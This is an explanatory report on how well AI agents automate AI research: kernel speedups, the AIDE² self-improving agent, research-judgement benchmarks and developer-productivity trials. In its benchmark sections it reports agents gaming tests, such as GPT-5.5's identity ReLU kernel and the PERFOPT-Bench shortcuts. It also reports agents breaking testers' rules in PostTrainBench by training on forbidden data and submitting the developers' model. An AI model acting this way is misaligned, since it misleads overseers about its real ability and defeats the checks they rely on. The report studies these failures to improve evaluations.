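The two figures give an estimate of the kernel's share of training time, assuming it gained as much speed in training as in the tests. If a training run that took 1,000 hours now takes 990, the faster kernel saved 10 hours. A kernel running at 1.23 times its old speed takes about 19% less time, so it must have originally taken about 53 hours. If "23% faster" instead means 23% less time, it originally took about 43 hours. The kernel therefore accounted for roughly 4–5% of the original run, and even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by no more than that.

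A 1% reduction in training time takes one day off a 100-day run. That is useful when a run occupies thousands of chips, but it would hardly affect the next model's release date. The saving in engineers' time may be more important. Google DeepMind says that optimising such a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments, which frees the experts for other work, including kernels they would not otherwise have had time to optimise.

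The 2025 announcement includes no figure for the overall effect of other results. AlphaEvolve sped up a version of the FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%, but Google DeepMind did not say how much this sped up training or running a whole model. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming version of Google's AI chip, the TPU. Chip designers confirmed that the simplified circuit was correct, but software that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

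A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, Google's database system, writes to storage. The update has no new figures for Gemini's training time or for the capacity recovered by the scheduling rule, so the 1% and 0.7%, both measured by Google itself, are still the best published evidence of AlphaEvolve's effect on Google's computing as a whole.

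Some outside customers have reported much larger gains from AlphaEvolve. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, sped up the training and use of its molecular models about fourfold. These figures cover the whole training process for a particular model, while the 1% for Gemini comes from improving one kernel. The customers' code may also have been easier to improve than Google's, which specialists had been tuning for years.

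## Whether a measured gain survives outside the test

Google used a 23% faster kernel in real training and found that it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Most benchmarks report only how much faster the individual piece of code runs. In 2026, several research groups tested faster code written by AI systems under conditions that had not counted towards the score, such as new inputs, other chips or a complete model. Many of the gains were smaller in these tests, and some turned out never to have been real.

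### Kernels under stricter tests

Much of this work builds on KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which an AI system writes a kernel to replace code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The score is the speedup over PyTorch.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made two changes to this test. First, it turned on a PyTorch setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent Nvidia chips, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The original test left it off, so a model could get a large speedup just by using the same feature. Second, it checked each kernel on more varied inputs. The original inputs were all between 0 and 1, and GPT-5.5 had exploited this on ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Its kernel returned the input unchanged, which was correct for every number in the test, and scored a speedup of 374x.

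With a faster PyTorch setting and extra inputs, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the other six models did better. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on about half of the problems. On problems that chain several operations together, the faster PyTorch setting alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the extra inputs then lowered it only to 0.85x. The slow baseline therefore inflated these scores far more than cheating did. The models had to write each kernel without running it, so agents that can test and revise their code may do better.

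Whether a kernel runs faster than PyTorch also depends on the chip. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), the share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on Nvidia's A100 chip to 76% on its L20.

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) put kernels from five agents into complete models and compared them with the kernels that companies already use to run such models. Individual kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the existing ones, but no agent made the complete models more than 1.25 times as fast. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. Of the agents' best kernels for whole layers, 37% worked separately but broke when the same agents' kernels for smaller operations were also running. Claude Code matched or beat an agent called KDA at every level of the isolated tests, but KDA's overall score on complete models was three times as high.

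Even a kernel that works perfectly can speed up only its own share of the running time. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured this share at 8.9% to 58.2% across seven workloads. In transformers, the type of network behind language models, 80–86% of the time goes to matrix multiplication and attention routines that specialists have already tuned. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this limits the realistic gain for the whole model to about 1%.

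### An agent that improves research agents

The same question applies to agents that improve other agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes an experiment at Weco AI, a company that sells a research agent. The system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve a program within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the first agent's code, and the system tests the new version on three kinds of task: training models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving harnesses. The inner agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the system grades it on separate data. The system keeps a rewrite only if this hidden grade beats the best so far, and each new rewrite starts from the last one kept.

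The system ran for eight days without human help and tried 99 rewrites, of which it accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 that Weco's own agent scored, which people had developed over two years. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Most of the changes affected how the agent searches and what it remembers. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, so nearly all of its attempts descended from one first draft. The final version switches between five general strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Another change repaired a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever one failed. That repair could have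 raised the grade without making the agent better at research, which is one reason to test the agent on other tasks.

Srikanth and colleagues tested on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites: MLE-bench, FML-bench, ALE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest problems with no known perfect answer, and the WeatherBench 2 task is to improve a physics-based weather model. In the table, version 47 is the fifth accepted rewrite and version 85 is the last.

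| Agent | ALE-Bench score | MLE-bench percentile | FML-bench improvement | WeatherBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Version 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Weco's human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

Both later versions beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the improvement carried over to new tasks. The evidence of an advantage over the human-built agent is weaker. On FML-bench and MLE-bench, version 85's lead is about the size of the measurement error or smaller. On ALE-Bench the lead is clear, but the human-built agent did no better there than the starting agent, a stripped-down version of an older Weco product. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent.

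"Recursive self-improvement" is also a generous description, because the language models stayed the same throughout and Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting in the main run. Srikanth and colleagues tested separately whether version 47 would be better at rewriting, since improvements could then build on each other. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grade was 0.780 with version 47 doing the rewriting and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Version 47 reached that level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but they consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion.

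### From an isolated kernel to a training loop

Srikanth and colleagues also measured how often their agents' kernels were fast only in the test. After each agent had optimised kernels in isolation, the team inserted them into programs that train GPT-2 or one of two image-recognition networks, giving 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The team counted a combination as reward hacking if the kernel's speedup in isolation was above 1.02x and the kernel either crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup there. A kernel that is 3 times as fast in isolation but only 1.2 times as fast in training would count.

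The starting agent failed in 55% of the 38 combinations (about 21), version 47 in 39% (about 15) and version 85 in 32% (about 12). The human-built agent also failed in 39%, so version 85 had only three fewer failures than it did.

The rule would also count a legitimate kernel as reward hacking if it was fast in isolation but slowed down in training because it had to share memory with other operations. The percentages are better understood as the share of combinations in which a speedup failed to carry over. A falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has become more honest. The rate would also fall if the agent produced fewer kernels that were fast in isolation, because only those can count as failures.

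### Shortcuts in PERFOPT-Bench

In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed agents' work to find out how the agents had reached suspiciously high speedups. They tested seven agent set-ups, each combining one of five models with one of three harnesses, on 12 C programs. These included a database engine, a climate model and a text processor, and all contained deliberately slow code. The agents could run a visible test but not the hidden ones that decided whether a solution was correct.

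Some of the first results were far too high to come from normal optimisation. *PERFOPT-Bench* lists seven shortcuts that the audit uncovered, with apparent speedups of up to 492.8x. In four of them, the program produced the expected answers without doing the work. Cui and colleagues later required dictionary lookups in one task to return a value the program had stored, rather than one worked out from the key. An agent can work out a value from its key only if the test data follow a pattern, so the trick would be useless with real data.

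Cui and colleagues threw out these results, tightened the instructions and ran the tasks again. The climate model task, which had shown an apparent 110x speedup, never produced a valid result. The other six speedups ranged from 1.0x to 13.1x, with three still above 10x. Agents that take shortcuts can evidently also do real optimisation when the shortcut is blocked.

Six of the seven shortcuts came from set-ups with GPT-5.5 and one from Kimi K2.6. Cui and colleagues warn against treating these counts as rates, because they audited only suspicious results and a single expert judged them. A shortcut with a believable speedup of 8x could have gone unnoticed.

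Shortcuts can also be hard to define. A company that always processes the same kind of data can sensibly tune its program for that data. Cui and colleagues suggest replacing the test data with equivalent data and checking whether the speedup remains.

### Rule-breaking in PostTrainBench

Some agents also break the testers' explicit rules. In a later round of PostTrainBench tests, Rank and colleagues' AI judge flagged 23 cases of forbidden training data among five of the agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs (14%). Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

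Eight of Opus 4.6's flags were on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Opus 4.6 had only 12 runs on it, so if each flag belongs to a different run, the judge flagged two-thirds of those runs. Flagged runs receive the untrained model's score, which may partly explain Opus 4.6's weak result on HumanEval.

The violations ranged from training directly on the test questions to disguising them as newly written examples. Kimi K2.5 submitted the developers' finished model after its own training attempts failed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with a particular commercial model, then did so about seven hours in. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. Some violations may have been accidental, since one public dataset stores its test questions under the label "train". The judge can also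 make errors, so the true number of violations could be higher or lower.

### Contamination

An agent can also benefit from a test's solutions without breaking any rule if those solutions, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and it may let the model reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.

The NanoGPT speedrun is particularly vulnerable to memorization because the code for every record is public. The training data of a model trained in 2026 probably includes every record in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. METR largely avoided the problem by starting its agents from a recent record, so there were few later solutions they could have memorized. This protection weakens as people publish new records and developers train new models, so testers have to keep switching to more recent starting records.

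Each of the 140 tasks in *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the strongest published method the team could reproduce. The agent has to beat that method without searching the web, so it gains nothing by remembering it. The evaluation code is locked, and the agent can't raise its score by building a much larger model. Lyu and colleagues also test each method in at least three settings and combine the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63.

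Unpublished problems offer stronger protection, but outsiders can't inspect a secret test, and the testers need new problems once the old ones leak.

How much contamination matters depends on what the score is used for. A company that wants faster code has no reason to care whether the agent remembered a technique or invented it. But the difference is crucial for predicting whether AI can advance research beyond what people already know.

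### How harnesses and best runs change a score

In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex, the harness its developer built for it, but only 7.7% in the open-source harness OpenCode, barely above the untrained models' 7.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in OpenCode as in Claude Code, so how much the harness matters depends on the model.

A better harness can make up for a weaker model. When Srikanth and colleagues gave each run a budget of $20 on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the version 85 harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting harness. The starting harness did worse partly because 48 of its runs at this budget ended early when their prompts grew too long.

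A single run can make a harness look better or worse than it is. On PERFOPT-Bench, GPT-5.5 averaged a 9.2x speedup in OpenCode and 7.8x in Codex over the 11 tasks that both completed. But in three separate first attempts at one task, GPT-5.5 in Codex reached 7.8x, 10.8x and 11.5x, so the difference between the two averages could easily be chance.

Leaving out failed tasks can also change a ranking. GLM-5.1 had the highest average in PERFOPT-Bench, 9.9x, but that average excludes two tasks on which it had no valid result, and the other models gained the least on those two. On the nine tasks that GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both completed in OpenCode, GPT-5.5 averaged 13.7x and GLM-5.1 averaged 9.8x.

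Reporting only the best run favours agents with erratic results, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

Picking the best of many measurements can also show a gain when nothing has improved. Suppose an agent times 100 equally fast versions of a program, and random variation gives each timing a standard deviation of 1%. The fastest timing will look about 2.5% better than average. Most recent NanoGPT records improve the time by less than that, so METR reran its agents' solutions before counting any gain.

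### Gains that survive

Many of these problems have fairly simple remedies. Agarwal and colleagues found a kernel with an apparent speedup of 283x that had filled in only 0.3% of its output. Checking the whole output would catch such an error. AIDE² automatically screened out misleading gains by using a grade the agent couldn't see. About a quarter of the rewrites it graded and rejected had beaten the best version so far on the visible scores but not on the hidden grade.

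Real improvements remain after such checks. Agarwal and colleagues independently confirmed speedups on 22 of 56 KernelBench problems for the best model they tested, with a median speedup of 1.24x. On 12 problems from recommendation systems, where specialists have left more to improve, 5 kernels beat the existing code, with a median speedup of 1.55x. They project that these kernels would make the whole system 8.6% faster but have not measured this directly. The Muon optimiser and AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini have proved useful in training large models.

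Agents also do better when the test resembles the real job. When Oliaro and colleagues kept the best kernels for small operations unchanged and had agents write layer kernels to fit them, the number of correct layer kernels rose from 45 to 80. Some of the failures in complete models therefore came from asking agents to optimise each part separately.

### What to look for in a reported speedup

A reader can judge most reported speedups by checking whether the testers give the following information:

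- the speed of the starting code compared with the best code people already use, with all standard settings turned on
- the time saved in the complete program or training run, as well as in the part the agent changed
- results on inputs the agent never saw and, if the claim is general, on more than one type of chip
- fresh timings of the final code, separate from those used to choose it
- the number of attempts, the average as well as the best result, and how failed runs count towards the score
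- the harness, time limit and budget, which should be the same for every model in a comparison
- whether solutions were public before the model's training ended, and whether the agent could search the web
- who inspected the code behind the largest gains, and whether they also checked a sample of ordinary ones.

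## Tests of open-ended research and research judgement

In the benchmarks covered so far, the testers choose the goal and the metric. A researcher often starts with only a question and has to decide how to approach it, which experiments are worth running and whether the results answer it.

Research judgement, or "research taste", is the ability to make these decisions well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Anthropic also includes knowing when an approach is a dead end. These skills are separate from writing code and keeping experiments running, so a researcher without them can do the engineering well and still learn very little.

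In 2026, agents fell far short of published research in two tests of these abilities but outperformed skilled people in two others.

### Answering unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, which protected against contamination. Researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

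One question was whether developers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns, without using the correct answers, when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for GPUs and full web access. The six days include a 24-hour extension that the agents received after handing in drafts their own AI reviewer had rated "Weak Reject".

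The authors rejected both papers. On a six-point scale, the personality paper got a 2 (reject) and the detector paper a 1 (strong reject).

The agents had other problems, but they handled the engineering competently. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote literature reviews that impressed the authors. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable and similar to the authors' own early ideas.

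The agents did worse once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. With more than 100 hours left, it concluded that looking inside the model could not help, and wrote a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few methods doesn't show that every method would fail. The paper also proposed a detector that uses only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones.

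The agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. They also stopped following some instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

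To check whether the harness had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and kept only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It did find a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

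Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a "weak accept" or better. If that were the true rate, both agents would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Neither paper came close to acceptance, though. The experiment is more informative about how agents fail, because the same mistakes appeared on both questions and with a second model.

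The grading may also be biased, because Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Anonymous peer review would avoid some of these biases, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that are accepted.

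### Matching a method the agent has never seen

Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, avoids the need for a human grader by measuring agents against a known improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results. The agents had to discover a machine learning technique that improves results as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique that the models had never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

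The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, but their best attempts achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye conclude that AI can't yet automate AI research, and add in their subtitle that "it will claim otherwise".

The agents didn't have to reinvent SDPO, since another new technique with the same gain would have counted. But SDPO is a hard target because it worked well enough to publish. Many research projects produce no improvement, so an agent that reaches 15% of a published gain may be closer to a typical researcher than it appears. Epoch AI has reported on only one technique so far, and agents might do much better or worse on another.

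### Weak-to-strong supervision

Agents did far better on an AI safety problem. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which a group of Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one.

The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

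The agents had more time than the researchers, ten times as long if the researchers worked 40 hours each. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, the same weakness that many AI-written kernels showed outside their tests.

Anthropic presents the project as open-ended research, while Kirgis and colleagues list it among the tasks that a program can score. Both descriptions are partly right. The agents chose their own approach, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents never had to decide what would count as an answer.

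### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, built TasteVal to measure how well a model designs experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, which always runs Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and last up to 120 hours.

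The eight tasks include selecting training text, training language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret to prevent contamination, but they have published another task, which they did not use. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The score is a small model's average loss across the languages. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, but the raw text contains only 12 million in Zulu. The Researcher has to decide whether to repeat the Zulu text four or five times or give some of its share to other languages, and how much chip time to use for testing these options.

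The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they started. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budgets as the models, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

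| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

A multiplier of 2.30 is equivalent to matching in about 17 hours what the expert achieved in 40. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over six runs per task against the best of at least two experts. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. The intervals are wide mainly because the multipliers vary so much from task to task. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, so the table gives Fable 5.1's result on the other seven.

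Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the best models' final scores, normalised against the expert's solution, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace. At these rates, the multiplier would grow eightfold in nine months and the normalised score about 1.5-fold.

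The two trends can both be right because extra chip time usually brings diminishing gains. Suppose each doubling of chip time adds 0.1 to a researcher's score, and the expert scores 1. A model twice as efficient would score only 1.1, and one eight times as efficient would score 1.3. The three-month doubling therefore matters most to a company short of chips for experiments, and does not mean that the models' solutions become twice as good every three months.

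Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models can predict the results of experiments. This skill should help with designing experiments, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, given the previous experiments and their scores. The models have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the best accuracy that random variation would allow. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. This improvement has been gradual, unlike the sudden change in the compute multiplier.

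### Choosing the next step or the next project

Anthropic has also tested judgement on much smaller decisions. It searched its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when the researcher's choice of next step sidetracked the work. It gave various Claude models the session up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the suggested step was better than the researcher's.

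Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher at 51% of the 129 moments, and Claude Mythos Preview did so at 64%. With so few moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Neither percentage shows that a model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. An overall comparison would also need moments when the researcher chose well. For example, if one choice in five was bad, and a model won 64% of the comparisons after bad choices and 30% after good ones, it would win 37% of all comparisons. The judge also saw what followed from the researcher's choice but not what would have followed from the model's suggestion, which might also have failed.

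Choosing between whole projects is harder to test, because even experts often disagree. Anthropic's TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. At first, the researchers agreed with each other only about as often as they would by chance. Anthropic therefore had them discuss their scores, and kept the comparisons they felt confident about.

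The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with 77% of the choices. But TASTE compares models' choices with experts' preferences and not with how the projects turned out, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right.

### Why the results disagree

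Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement. The agents whose papers were rejected ran Claude Opus 4.8, yet the same model had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best human attempts. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from the tests themselves.

One important difference is whether the agent has a score to work towards. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the metric and the validation data on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to about 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the metric, so they might have done worse without it too.

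Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Both models still had a description of the task and the information that a hidden score existed. The agents that wrote papers had much less guidance, since they had to decide what evidence would answer the question.

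An agent can do very well on TasteVal by combining known methods, whereas NeurIPS reviewers look for an original contribution. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, along with about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, and it found no newly invented components. The human experts did not invent any either: 72% of their solutions combined published components, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a component. TasteVal can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing methods, because its tasks did not lead either group to invent any.

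Results also depend on the judge, which in the next-step test was a Claude model. *ResearchGym* (2026), another benchmark of AI research, cites evidence that superficial novelty can fool AI judges and that their ratings of ideas correlate poorly with how well the ideas work in practice. A judge that is shown how the session ended should do better, but its grade still depends on a guess about what the model's suggestion would have achieved.

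The human comparisons are not equally hard to beat. TasteVal's experts had the same limits on chip time and total time as the models. In the NeurIPS experiment and InnovationEval, the agents competed with finished research that people had selected as worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the original researchers spent much longer on their papers than the agents' six days and used far more chip time. A skilled person with the same six days might also have failed.

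More money would probably not have made the rejected papers acceptable, because the agents left so much of their budget unspent. How an agent uses its budget seems to matter more. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, although the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no gain. Running many agents in parallel, as Anthropic did in its weak-to-strong project, may also protect against settling on an approach too early, because the others can continue when one agent reaches a dead end.

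In both the favourable and the unfavourable tests, agents could run experiments but misjudged how much the results proved. On TasteVal, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment made a similar mistake when they abandoned promising ideas after small tests.

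People also chose the problem in all of these projects. Whether that is a serious limit depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, agents could contribute a great deal to the next model even if they still can't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper.

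## How much AI speeds up real research: experiments, surveys and company data

Benchmarks measure what agents can do on a chosen task, but not how much sooner a team finishes its work when people use agents in their ordinary jobs, with old code, vague problems and colleagues who have to check the results. Researchers have tried to measure this speedup with controlled experiments. AI companies have published staff surveys and counts of code, and in 2026 one company let an outside team examine its internal data. The estimates range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because they measure different things.

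### METR's trials with software developers

In the best-known experiment, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR ran the experiment between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, who worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, so developers couldn't save it for the tasks where it helped most.

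Those tools are now far out of date, so the 19% is mainly of historical interest. The mistaken belief still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

In August 2025, METR started a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The last column of the table converts each change in time into an uplift. For example, a task that takes 18% less time has an uplift of 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22.

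| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Original developers in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers in the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks, based on conversations with participants, that AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

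The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, which removed many of the people who expected AI to help them most. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to risk having to work without AI.

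Even a few missing tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has five tasks. Four take ten hours each without AI and nine with it, and the fifth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI reduces the total from 60 hours to 38, a saving of 37%. If the developer leaves out the fifth task, the measured saving is only 10%. METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing tasks may be those where AI saves the most time.

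Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the hardest, the average time without AI would look too short. Others ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task took. The finished work could also differ, for example in how many tests the developer wrote.

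METR is considering several new designs. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, give everyone the same fixed tasks, or assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

A better trial of this kind still wouldn't measure how much AI speeds up research at an AI company, because the participants maintain open-source software. AI researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them.

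### Counting code at Anthropic

Companies can hardly make half their staff work without AI for months, so they mostly publish measurements of ordinary work. Anthropic counts the lines of code merged into its main codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024.

Anthropic's essay also gives the comparison period as 2021–2025. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so an eightfold increase relative to 2021–2025 would be a larger gain than one relative to 2024 alone.

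In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic's tracking has gaps and the remainder includes files generated by other software. A rough calculation supports this. If output per engineer is eight times the 2024 level and Claude is credited with 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work, so they are unlikely to have written all of that themselves.

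Anthropic acknowledges that an eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. An AI system may write more lines than a person would for the same function. It can also take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have paid someone for that work, so counting them as four years of saved labour would exaggerate their value.

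The code's quality seems to have improved. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. People now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, which limits how much the extra code speeds up the rest of the work.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates what eight times as much code implies for research. He finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output if each line is as useful as before and some standard economic assumptions hold. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

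A simple model shows how much the result depends on the quality of the code. Suppose that

research output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

where "other work" includes choosing experiments and interpreting results. If code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, output doubles, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If each new line is only half as useful as an old one, the useful code increases fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. A count of lines can't distinguish between these cases.

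Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds in a coding session without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. But a Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, and the rate can also change when staff give Claude different work. The rate also doesn't measure the time people spend preparing the task or checking the result.

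### What staff say about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the work they took on only because AI made it easy.

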